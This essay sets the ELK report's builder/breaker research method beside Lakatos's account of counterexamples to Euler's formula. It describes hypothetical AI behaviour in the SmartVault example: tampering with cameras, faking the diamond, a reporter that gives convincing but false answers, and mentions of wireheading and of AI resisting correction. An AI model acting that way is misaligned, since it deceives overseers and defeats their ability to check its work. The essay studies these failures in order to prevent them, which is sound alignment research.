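# The eliciting latent knowledge report as a dialogue of proposals and counterexamples

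## The hidden-knowledge problem and Lakatos's account of counterexamples

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. A model that predicts the future well may have worked out facts that no human can observe, and the problem is how to train it to report those facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and described it at length in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022 towards a solution, or at least towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

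Much of the ELK report is a sequence of attempts to train a model to answer honestly. The report proposes a training method, describes a world in which that method would produce false answers, and then proposes something else. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) had described a similar pattern nearly sixty years earlier in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a classroom dialogue about a theorem on solid shapes, and had named the ways people respond to counterexamples. The ELK report does not mention Lakatos, so reading it through his account is an interpretation.

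### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use one toy scenario throughout. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and of actuators that can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The core of that system is a predictor. Given what the camera has seen so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to predict their judgements, so the system can search through many action sequences and execute the one that leads to the best-looking video. The design is attractive because many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow step by step, but a person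 can still look at the predicted outcome.

The design fails because the search selects for videos that look good, and keeping the diamond safe is only one way to get such a video. The system could also swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing an untouched diamond while a thief takes the real one. The human judges rate these outcomes the same because they look the same on screen, and nothing in the procedure favours the one in which the diamond is still there.

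Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, perhaps including some that watch each other, but they do not want to depend on this. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors, and they see something unstable in adding ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Another option is not to build systems that choose plans beyond human understanding. They worry that such systems may be very effective, in which case somebody will have a strong incentive to build one anyway.

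*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore proposes asking the predictor. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond even after it no longer shows the real room. It could hardly get this right without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The predictor "knows" about the tampering in the fairly thin sense that the information is there and affects its output. The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is also a plain one that raises no deep puzzle about meaning and does not concern what the AI is trying to do. If evaluators could trust the answer, they could reject the plan on a "no" without understanding how the tampering worked.

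The predictor is a neural network that first builds a representation of what is going on and then turns it into a video. Christiano and colleagues add a second output branch, the reporter, which shares all of the first stage but answers questions instead of producing video. The reporter is hard to train because humans can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and its purpose is to handle the situations they don't. Such training might produce a direct translator, which translates the predictor's own representation of the world into human terms, as its designers want. It might instead produce a human simulator, which says what a human would believe after watching the same video and gives the same answers as the direct translator on easy cases.

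### A Bayes net in miniature

Arguing about reporters on paper requires some picture of what happens inside a predictor, and the ELK report uses Bayes nets for this. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow marks a dependence of one variable on another, with probabilities attached. Once the values of some nodes are known, the rules of probability determine how likely each combination of values is for the others.

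An example net has three nodes: theft (whether a thief has taken the diamond), tampering (whether someone has interfered with the camera) and screen (whether the screen shows a diamond). Arrows run from theft and from tampering to screen. In this example, a thief succeeds half the time, tampering happens one time in a hundred, and the two are independent. The camera shows a diamond exactly when one is there, unless someone has tampered with it, in which case it always shows one.

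Now the screen shows a diamond. The probability that the camera is sound and the diamond is in place is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The probability that the camera has been tampered with and shows a diamond is 0.01, and the diamond is gone in half of those cases. The probability of theft given the picture is therefore 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1 per cent, so anyone who reasons with this net will be confident that the diamond is still there.

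We can add a fourth node for the SmartVault's action sequence, with an arrow to tampering. If the sequence under consideration makes tampering certain, the screen will show a diamond whatever happens, so the picture is no evidence about theft and the chance of theft stays at one half. A predictor with this larger net forecasts the video perfectly. Nobody watching the screen will see the tampering or the risk of theft, but the predictor represents both in its tampering and theft nodes, and a good reporter would read them from there.

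The predictor in the ELK report is a bigger version of the same thing. It fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the action sequence, infers a joint probability distribution over everything else, and outputs its distribution for the second part of the video. Christiano and colleagues also model the human as using a Bayes net, whose nodes may differ from the predictor's. A person might have a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. Translating between the two is easy in this case, because one can go through the points, find the diamond, and check which human description fits, but other human concepts may be harder to find.

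Christiano and colleagues model a trained network as a Bayes net because the model is simple enough to see exactly what an honest or a dishonest reporter would compute. But they expect a real network to use a messy mixture of heuristics and several kinds of reasoning.

### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

Each training method in the ELK report comes with the conjecture that a reporter trained this way will answer truthfully. An imagined world in which the reporter answers falsely is a counterexample. Lakatos writes about what happens after someone has proposed a conjecture, given a reason to believe it, and met a case that does not fit.

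According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016, revised June 2026), Lakatos (1922–1974) left Hungary after the failed uprising of 1956, wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge, and spent the rest of his life at the London School of Economics, where he also developed a theory of scientific research programmes. The thesis led to a series of four articles in 1963 and 1964, and an expanded version appeared after his death as a book, *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). Lakatos thought that mathematics grows more like science as Karl Popper had described it, through guesses and serious attempts to refute them. He was arguing against the view that mathematics accumulates certainties, each deduced from the last.

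The articles are written as a conversation between a teacher and precocious pupils named after Greek letters. The footnotes give the real history, in which nineteenth-century mathematicians held many of the pupils' positions.

The class begins with polyhedra, solids with flat polygonal faces. Count the vertices (V), the edges (E) and the faces (F) of any familiar one and the same relation appears:

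V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750 and checked it on prisms, pyramids and other polyhedra. The pupils guess that it holds for all polyhedra, and the Teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The proof has three steps, which the cube can illustrate.

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch what remains flat on a blackboard. The cut lowers F by one and the stretching changes none of the counts, so for the cube we now have 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. It remains to show that every such flat network gives 1.
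2. Draw diagonals across the faces of the network until only triangles are left. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, and these cancel. The cube's five remaining squares take five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Some removals take away an edge and a face. Others take away two edges, a vertex and a face. The total does not move in either case. In the end a single triangle is left, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

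The total was 1 at the end, so it was 1 all along, and putting the missing face back makes it 2.

One pupil, Delta, is ready to call this a theorem. Others are less sure, because each step depends on an assumption, or lemma. The proof assumes that every polyhedron will lie flat once it has lost a face, that a diagonal always creates a new face, and that triangles come off only in the two ways described. The Teacher admits that he cannot vouch for these lemmas. He proposes to use the word "proof" for a thought-experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller conjectures, which doesn't guarantee that the original is true but gives critics more specific claims to criticize.

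Gamma, another pupil, immediately challenges one of them. Removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's network removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the assumption behind step 3 is false. Yet the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, which refutes a lemma, while a global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself. A counterexample that is only local shows that the argument is poor but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

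The Teacher naturally tries to repair the lemma, by allowing only triangles on the boundary to be removed. Gamma then finds an order in which removing the eighth of the cube's ten triangles, by then on the boundary, takes away two edges and no vertex, leaving two separate triangles. The Teacher retreats again, claiming only that some order of removal works. This third version is much less obvious than the first, but it is better. According to Lakatos's footnotes, H. Reichardt proposed a proof in 1941 that such an order exists whenever the network lies flat.

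### Solids that break the formula

Global counterexamples are more serious, and Lakatos has several.

A cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier published this case in 1812–13. He had found it in a friend's mineral collection, which included double crystals with an opaque crystal inside a translucent one.

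The next counterexample is a pair of tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) joined along an edge. Separately they have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 8 faces. Joining them merges two pairs of vertices and one pair of edges, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Lhuilier missed this one, and F. C. Hessel found it twenty years later.

The last example is a picture frame made of four pieces of wood with mitred corners around a rectangular opening. The front and back each have four outer and four inner vertices, which makes 16. They also each have four outer edges, four inner edges and four mitre lines, and eight more edges connect front to back, which makes 32. Each piece of wood has four exposed faces, which makes 16. Vertices minus edges plus faces is therefore 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

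Gamma responds to the hollow cube by proposing that the class scrap both the formula and the proof and try something entirely different, since one counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten. Lakatos calls this surrender. Gamma's logic is right, since the claim about all polyhedra is false. But giving up leaves unexplained why the formula worked for all those prisms and pyramids, and Cauchy's argument may well contain part of the explanation. The Teacher, who remarks that "Columbus did not reach India but he discovered something quite interesting," drops the conjecture in its original form but keeps the proof.

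Delta rejects the counterexample, calling the hollow cube a monster and not a polyhedron. By "polyhedron" he means a surface, and a hollow cube has two surfaces, so he counts it as two polyhedra, each of which obeys the formula. This is monster-barring, which means saving a conjecture by redefining its terms so that the troublesome case no longer counts. The twin tetrahedra form a single connected surface, so Delta needs a new definition, under which exactly two polygons must meet at every edge (four meet at the edge the twins share). The picture frame satisfies that definition. Delta then adds that for a genuine polyhedron, every point in space lies on some plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. This requirement excludes the frame, because every plane through a point in the middle of its opening cuts the frame in two separate places.

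E. de Jonquières proposed that last definition in earnest in 1890. Lakatos notes in a footnote that it also excludes some ordinary concave solids. The wording of "all polyhedra satisfy V − E + F = 2" stays the same throughout, while the word "polyhedron" covers fewer and fewer solids. Alpha, who has supplied most of the monsters, suggests that Delta save time and define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. In *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, Downing asks why the monster-barrers did not give the narrower definition at the start if they had always meant it.

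Still, some redefinition is legitimate. Before the hollow cube was proposed as a counterexample, nobody had needed to decide whether a polyhedron was a solid or a surface, and the Teacher grants that a counterexample counts as objective criticism only where people agree on what the terms mean. He objects that Delta writes each new definition to exclude the latest counterexample and never re-examines the proof.

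Beta is more candid than Delta. He accepts that these solids are polyhedra and that the conjecture fails for them, and he lists them as exceptions. He first claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. After being reminded of the twins, he also excludes polyhedra with "multiple structure". This is piecemeal exception-barring, and its weakness is that Beta can't know whether his list is complete. So he tries a bolder version of exception-barring and claims the formula only for convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. This narrower claim seems safe, and it excludes all three of the awkward solids.

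The restriction also excludes many dented solids that obey the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a neater example, a cube with a square hole drilled through it. Like the picture frame, it has a tunnel, but it has no mitre lines, so the faces at the two ends of the tunnel are square rings. Its vertices, edges and faces give 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so a ban on tunnels excludes a solid for which the formula is true. Beta may have restricted the claim too much, and he cannot be certain that he has restricted it enough. In both versions, he guessed where to draw the boundary without asking where Cauchy's argument breaks down.

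### Putting the broken step into the theorem

The Teacher's own method starts from that question. If we remove a face from the picture frame, as step 1 requires, the rest cannot be stretched flat, because the frame would inflate into a ring rather than a ball. The frame is both a global counterexample and a local one, because it refutes the first lemma as well as the theorem. So the Teacher makes the first lemma a condition of the theorem. He calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat after losing a face, and he claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. The hollow cube and the twin tetrahedra are not simple either, so the condition excludes all three counterexamples. In this method, called lemma-incorporation, one finds the step of the proof that the counterexample violates and adds it to the theorem as a condition.

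Alpha replies with a small cube standing in the middle of the top face of a larger one, which Delta names the crested cube. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It has no cavity or tunnel, so Beta's list does not cover it. It is also simple, so it refutes the Teacher's improved theorem.

This time the proof fails at step 2. What is left of the large cube's top face is a ring around the base of the small one. A line drawn across the ring from its outer to its inner boundary doesn't divide it in two, so the line adds an edge but no new face. With one square face removed, the flat network gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 instead of 1, and the first line across the ring lowers this to 1, which accounts for the entire surplus in the final count.

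Beta expects the Teacher to require triangular faces, which would work but would exclude the cube. The lemma that failed was only that a diagonal cuts any face in two. Faces that satisfy it are called "simply-connected", and the new theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for any simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply-connected. The class began with "everything that is P is also Q" and ended with "everything that is P′ is also Q", where P′ combines the assumptions the proof relies on.

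Lakatos calls "simple" and "simply-connected" proof-generated concepts. Nobody would have had a reason to sort crystals this way just by looking at them. The concepts came from the search for the place where an argument failed. *Proofs and Refutations* gives several better-known examples, including uniform convergence in analysis. Cauchy had claimed that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is also continuous. This is false as stated, but true if the functions approach their limit at a common rate everywhere. Mathematicians found that condition by analyzing Cauchy's proof.

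Lemma-incorporation and exception-barring can look alike because both end in a narrower claim. Beta, by now half converted, places them on one scale. At one end, people bar exceptions without looking at the proof. Further along, they glance at it for ideas, and the best of them analyse it carefully, which is practically what the Teacher does. The restricted claim may not show which response someone has made, so one has to look at where the restriction came from. The Teacher cautions that proving improves a conjecture mainly in young, growing theories, and that in a mature one the theorem may be no different from the original guess.

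### Hidden lemmas

Alpha thinks the new theorem is perfect, but Gamma produces a cylinder as a counterexample. It has three faces (the top, the bottom and the jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, not the 2 that the formula requires. The cylinder is simple, because removing the bottom lets the rest stretch flat. Its faces also count as simply-connected. That condition requires every diagonal to cut its face in two, and it holds vacuously because faces without vertices have no diagonals. The cylinder is therefore a global counterexample but not a local one, since it refutes the theorem without refuting any lemma on the list.

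Alpha, who had mocked Delta for barring monsters, now says that no serious mathematician would consider a cylinder a polyhedron. When that fails, he says that the proof always relied on unstated assumptions, which Lakatos calls hidden lemmas. He says everyone knew that the network must stay in one piece whichever face one removes, whereas a cylinder without its jacket falls into two discs, and that diagonals can divide any non-triangular face into triangles. Gamma accepts the assumptions but disputes that anyone had them in mind before the cylinder appeared. Delta had defended himself in the same way when he said what he had always meant by "polyhedron".

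The remedy is to state the hidden lemma and add it to the list. The cylinder then refutes a stated lemma as well as the original conjecture, but it is no longer a counterexample to the theorem because it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. So whether a counterexample is only global, or both global and local, depends on how much of the argument people have written down. The pupil Lambda draws three rules from this. Mathematicians should try to prove a conjecture and refute it at the same time. When they find a global counterexample, they should find the lemma it violates, uncovering a hidden one if necessary, and make that lemma a condition of the theorem. When they find a local counterexample, they should check whether it is also global.

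Gamma thinks any lemma will do if the counterexample violates it. Lambda answers that one could then exclude the cylinder by declaring that all polyhedra have at least 17 edges. This would also exclude the cube, which has 12. Cauchy's proof doesn't use the number 17, and Lambda considers a lemma that plays no part in the proof as arbitrary as anything Delta invented.

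## The rules of the game and what its worst-case standard can refute

Lakatos's pupils change sides freely, but Christiano and colleagues divide the argument between two fixed roles. A builder proposes training strategies for ELK, and a breaker looks for cases in which they fail, though one researcher can play both roles.

### A round of the game

Each round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
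2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can try to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

In the simplest round, the builder proposes training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker tests this in a world where the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets. The builder hopes training will produce the direct translator, but the breaker points out that it could produce the human simulator instead. Both reporters give the same answers to every training question, so the builder has to find another strategy.

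At step 5, the builder may ask for more details of the scenario and look for a contradiction in them, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all. If either works, the strategy survives and the breaker needs a new test case. If both fail, the builder can usually revise the good reporter, perhaps by borrowing ideas from the bad one. The builder needs a new strategy only once the breaker has won this exchange.

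*My research methodology* (2021), a blog post by Christiano that describes the same way of working nine months before the ELK report, gives an example of a scenario that turned out to be inconsistent. Christiano had imagined an AI that predicts human behaviour by simulating the world at the level of atoms. This was impossible because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the scenario was easy to repair. An AI could reason about some things at a high level and still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or just alien. The original difficulty then returned, so Christiano resumed looking for a better algorithm.

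A test case needs only the details that affect whether the strategy works. The breaker must say how the predictor makes its predictions, for example, but not who is president in the imagined world. The test case also doesn't have to be realistic. Christiano and colleagues require a strategy to work for a predictor that uses a Bayes net, however messy real networks turn out to be, because such a predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. The builder can still object that a simplification leaves out something important, such as a feature of how people learn, and demand a test case that includes it.

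Most rounds stay informal. The builder might start with a loose idea such as "only label the cases we're confident about", which many different training strategies could use, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that is hard, the builder fills in more details, which makes the breaker's job easier. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the way a mathematician leaves a proof informal, believing it could be formalized. If nobody could make a vague counterexample precise, they would take this as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

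Christiano and colleagues define the direct translator and the human simulator more precisely by writing them as short programs, so that the difference between them no longer depends on a metaphor about translation. Their example uses the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in this example see only the number of live cells in each 1000 × 1000 block, and they explain the changing numbers by imagining objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor uses the real rules to assign probabilities to complete histories of the grid. When someone asks whether an object will be at a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories that have the corresponding pattern of cells there and then. The human simulator converts each history into block counts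 and calculates what a person would conclude from them.

### What the breaker has to show

A false answer is not enough for the breaker to win, because a model might give one out of ignorance or because it has misunderstood the question. The breaker has to show three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
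- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete, and the situation should be a central example of robbery or tampering. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with it is a central example. A thief who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

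A convincing fake in the SmartVault meets all three conditions. The model can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room", the real diamond is clearly gone, and the model predicts a picture of a diamond because it predicts that the fake will be there. People may not understand how the thief got in, but they know what it means for the diamond to be gone.

Knowledge is the hardest of these to define. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition and don't expect one until somebody has solved the problem, so they offer informal signs of knowledge. The signs can be illustrated with the question of whether someone has tampered with the camera. People roughly understand the effects of tampering, and whether it happens makes a large difference to what the model should predict. Some feature of the model's internal computation reliably accompanies tampering and helps the model predict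 the video. That feature is also why the model does well in the case at hand. If such a model gives the answer that nobody touched the camera, the answer conflicts with information the model is using.

These signs are not a test that anyone could run on an arbitrary network. The builder may also accept that a case shows all of them and still argue that the model didn't really know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that in such a dispute "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment." Its authors find this unsatisfying but think it does little harm for now, because every strategy they know of fails in cases where the model's knowledge isn't in doubt. They would already consider it significant progress if a strategy failed only in cases where people disagreed about what the model knew.

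### Narrow elicitation

The breaker's conditions restrict the problem to narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. The AI has to distinguish the ordinary explanation of why things look fine from the other possible explanations, but it doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle borderline cases.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Bob whose neurons contain tiny machines. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and the machines cause him to say 7. The AI may call this random, because people have no better account of how Bob picks a number. Then Alice asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". People would ordinarily explain this by saying that Bob learned the answer and remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, the AI would be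 unambiguously wrong to say that he answered correctly because he learned it in school. The AI need not explain how the machine works, and could even attribute the answer to chance, so long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says there is a good chance that answers this limited would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can decide later what they want from the distant future. If it is ever unclear whether the people in a predicted future are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

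The restriction leaves out some dangers. Suppose a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advert so carefully that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote his life to making paperclips. Looking back, he finds nothing wrong with how he reached this decision, so narrow questions about his life would not expose the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues hope to catch it by comparing many possible futures that look equally good to him now, in most of which he doesn't care about paperclips. They admit that this needs much more work and may require the AI to answer difficult questions about what would have happened otherwise. So even a strategy that the breaker fails to refute could depend on a second, unsolved problem before anyone could use it safely.

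### What a solution may cost

A strategy can also lose because it is too expensive. Christiano and colleagues compare it with an unaligned benchmark, the ordinary model that somebody would train if they did not care about honest answers. The benchmark consists of an architecture, a loss function (which scores the model's errors) and a procedure for finding parameters that make the loss small. A solution to ELK modifies the architecture so that the model can also answer questions, and it modifies the training procedure. It has to meet four conditions:

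- Training takes a similar amount of computation to training the benchmark.
- The finished model runs in a similar time.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to the benchmark's.
- When somebody does ask, it doesn't give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than another.

Without the limits on cost, the builder could propose that people study every prediction until they understand it. That might well produce honest labels, but it would not help if somebody else could deploy the unaligned model centuries earlier. Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive to deploy an unaligned model. Ideally, the extra cost would grow more slowly than the cost of the benchmark.

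This also lets the breaker win by describing a world where the strategy works but costs far too much. It limits what arguments on paper can settle, too. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that it matters a great deal whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unaligned one, and that people will have to measure this.

### Why one story is enough

The builder is trying to establish a claim of the following form:

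There is a strategy S such that, for every plausible world W, S produces an honest reporter in W at an acceptable cost.

The breaker can refute a particular strategy S by describing one plausible world W in which it fails, however unlikely W is and without running an experiment. A single world can also refute a whole family of strategies. For example, if a human simulator gets a perfect score in some world whenever training rewards only agreement with human labels, then changing the labellers or the number of labels won't help unless it changes what the labels contain.

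The claim that a strategy works in practice concerns the models people actually build, so a coherent story about some other model does not refute it. A critic would have to show that real models behave as in the story, or are at least likely to. This usually takes experiments, and the relevant models may not exist yet.

Readers can easily mistake a claim that something could happen for a prediction that it will. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski considers wireheading, in which an AI system seizes control of its own reward signal. Alignment researchers who raise this possibility are making a breaker's point, which is that reward signals can't rule it out. Someone who read a lot of their research might think they were confident that AI systems trained on rewards will wirehead. But the breaker would also challenge a plan that relied on wireheading, by asking what happens if the system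 doesn't do it.

Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for insisting on the worst case. The first is that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Any method that assumes AI systems cannot outsmart people is vulnerable to this, and there may be no clear warning until the danger is close. The second is that researchers can work faster. They can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and they can use simple, extreme examples because a worst-case strategy has to handle those too.

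"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two hoped-for outcomes of the game. In one, the builder finds a strategy that appears to work on paper, which people could then start testing in practice. In the other, the breaker finds a test case that defeats every algorithm anybody can think of and weakens the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Christiano had already described a second "victory condition" for his research, which was a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

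Neither outcome would be a proof. A strategy with no known counterexample may have an unknown one, and defeating a hundred strategies doesn't show that the next will fail. The second outcome also requires a single test case that defeats every strategy, which is more than is needed to rule out a worst-case solution, since each strategy could fail in a different world. But a shared test case would be far more useful, because people could study what makes it hard.

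Judgments about whether a solution exists therefore rest largely on intuition. In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50 per cent and attributed his optimism to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end with either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. In the ELK report, he gives perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible.

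### Where the method came from

*My research methodology*, which Christiano published in March 2021, is about alignment in general. He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might prevent this and thinking of a plausible story about how the algorithm fails. One of these stories already describes the central failure in the SmartVault example, where an AI hacks the cameras to show people a fiction.

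Christiano and colleagues also point to a similar earlier method, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* from 2015. They say they care more about the day-to-day process of research than about the underlying philosophy, and are more open to weird counterexamples, which seem plausible but unlikely. They don't claim their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. They want it to do the job that proof does in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones.

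Christiano finds a closer parallel in computer science, where algorithm designers often consider the worst case. A theorist might imagine a network of two dense clusters with only two connections between them, and tell a story about how the algorithm fails there. She can then write down the entire network and check. Christiano accepts that nobody can do this for a story about the world, and that the theorist therefore has a clearer idea of what counts as a hard case. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out the full network either. He also points to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions of security.

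A commenter on Christiano's post compares his method to counterexample-guided program synthesis, a way of getting a computer to write a program that works for every input. The computer proposes a program and searches for an input on which the program fails. If it finds one, it adds the input to a list, looks for a program that handles everything on the list, and searches again.

Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers. The computer might first try "return the first number", which fails on 1 and 2. "Return the second number" works for that pair but fails on 3 and 1. The next candidate, "return the first number if it is larger, and otherwise the second", works for both pairs and all others. The task was to find a program that works for all inputs, but the computer never has to do this in one step. At any moment, it is looking either for one bad input or for a program that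 works for a short list of inputs.

ELK has the same structure, with training strategies in place of programs and plausible worlds in place of inputs. Each counterexample becomes a test case that later strategies have to handle. But it is easy to check whether a program has returned the larger number, and for some programs a computer can prove that no bad input exists. In ELK, people have to judge whether a world is plausible and whether the reporter has knowingly given a false answer. If the breaker can't find a counterexample, the breaker may just have run out of ideas.

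Another commenter quotes the computer scientist Nancy Lynch on how she and her colleagues worked on impossibility proofs. They often tried to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then looked for an algorithm that would do it, and then went back to the proof. This is very close to Lambda's rule of trying to prove a conjecture and refute it at the same time.

### Which stories count

The game depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that a loose reading would require protection against anything logically and physically possible, while a strict one would count only failures that are fairly likely. Christiano replied that he saw no need for a firm line, because the most plausible remaining failure can become less plausible over time until it is obviously not worth worrying about.

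In practice, he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Rohin Shah, who liked the general approach, objected that one story seems to work against every proposal. Someone trains a model but fails to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in all the circumstances they did consider but fails when the other one comes up. Shah noted that even a group of people with AI assistance will overlook something.

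Christiano said that this was roughly where he starts. He then asks what rule the model has learned and why it would lead to disaster in that circumstance. He can demand more detail about any part of the story, but only a limited number of times before he has to admit it seems plausible enough. Shah accepted this but thought the method took a fair amount of intuition and that he couldn't apply it himself, which he said was a comment on his own abilities and not on how good the method was.

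If sympathetic experts can't tell which stories Christiano would accept, they can't be sure that a strategy has failed until they ask him. This is still a problem for a method meant to serve as a proof, because much of a proof's value is that a stranger can check it. The problem is less serious for the ELK report's own counterexamples, which describe a specific bad reporter and explain why it would do well in training, since a critic can at least check that part.

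The ELK report excludes some failures. For example, a reporter might answer every question correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". Training data from before 2022 could not rule this out, but Christiano and colleagues don't count such cases because they expect ordinary techniques for discouraging arbitrary behaviour to deal with them.

The builder can also narrow the set of worlds by adding an assumption. In his 2021 post, Christiano allows himself to do this when all his algorithms look doomed, and he then throws out any story that violates the assumption. Lakatos's Beta does much the same when he limits Euler's formula to convex polyhedra. But Christiano also asks for an explanation of why an unrealistic feature of the story should excuse the failure. This would connect the assumption to the argument and bring it closer to the Teacher's method. Without that explanation,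 the builder could exclude whatever counterexample the breaker had just found.

Failing to find a failure story also doesn't show that none exists. When a commenter raised this, Christiano said it would matter only once somebody had an algorithm they couldn't break, which he thought was a long way off. He said that researchers should then try to explain why no failure story is possible, and that a good explanation might be a strong argument for safety. Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on practical systems, and that people fail to prevent them mainly because they don't give security enough priority. He conceded that he might change his mind if he worked through cases where careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways.

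### Objections to the worst case

Many people doubt that we can learn much about real neural networks from failure stories about such simple models, because real networks don't reason by running one tidy procedure. Christiano answers that capable networks will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or probabilistic inference. He has also seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails for simple reasoning will succeed for complex reasoning.

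This is a reasonable answer to whether the problem will arise, but it gives little indication of when. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this with a deliberately crude example. A method that stops working when a Bayes net reaches a billion parameters might keep working for a messy network until it reaches a trillion, because most of the network's parameters do not belong to one unified model of the world. Someone deciding whether to use the method next year would want to know which number applies, but they cannot learn that from a worst-case counterexample.

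Demski suggests a version of the game that takes probability into account. The builder argues only that a plan will probably work, and has to state the assumptions that make a given counterexample unlikely. For instance, a plan might need at least one of several coin flips to come up heads, and the breaker might reply that they could all come up tails. With ten coins, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be unacceptable if the result would be a catastrophe, but with billions of coins it is negligible. One unlikely counterexample may also suggest many others like it, and together they could be too probable to ignore.

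The probabilistic game is closer to the decisions people face. But the breaker can no longer win just by telling a coherent story, because the players also have to agree on roughly how likely the story is. They may have very little evidence about that for a network nobody has built. The worst-case standard avoids this difficulty by making probabilities irrelevant, which also makes its verdicts hard to turn into estimates of risk.

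Demski also prefers to see the game as cooperative. The builder and the breaker both want a plan that works, but the builder tries to avoid rejecting good plans, while the breaker tries to avoid accepting bad ones. A helpful breaker looks for a counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can raise only minor technical objections, the plan may be promising but need more detail.

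A more serious complaint, from a commenter on Demski's post, is that researchers who rule out a method whenever someone imagines a danger may end up exploring only a tiny, contorted part of the space of possible solutions. His example is a network that has already learned a great deal from ordinary data and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. The breaker says that the network might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. The commenter suspects that the early rewards would strengthen the network's existing concept of a diamond, in which case this simple method might be fine. He wants people to ask under what conditions the bad outcome occurs, and thinks experiments could narrow this down. In his experience, people too often conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work and move on to something much more complicated.

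Demski replied that the rules already allow for this. The builder can make exactly the commenter's argument, and if it depends on a testable assumption, the builder's next move can be to test it. The commenter largely agreed and said he had been criticizing the game as he had seen people play it. Demski also admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he doesn't see how to generalize with confidence from today's models to far more capable ones.

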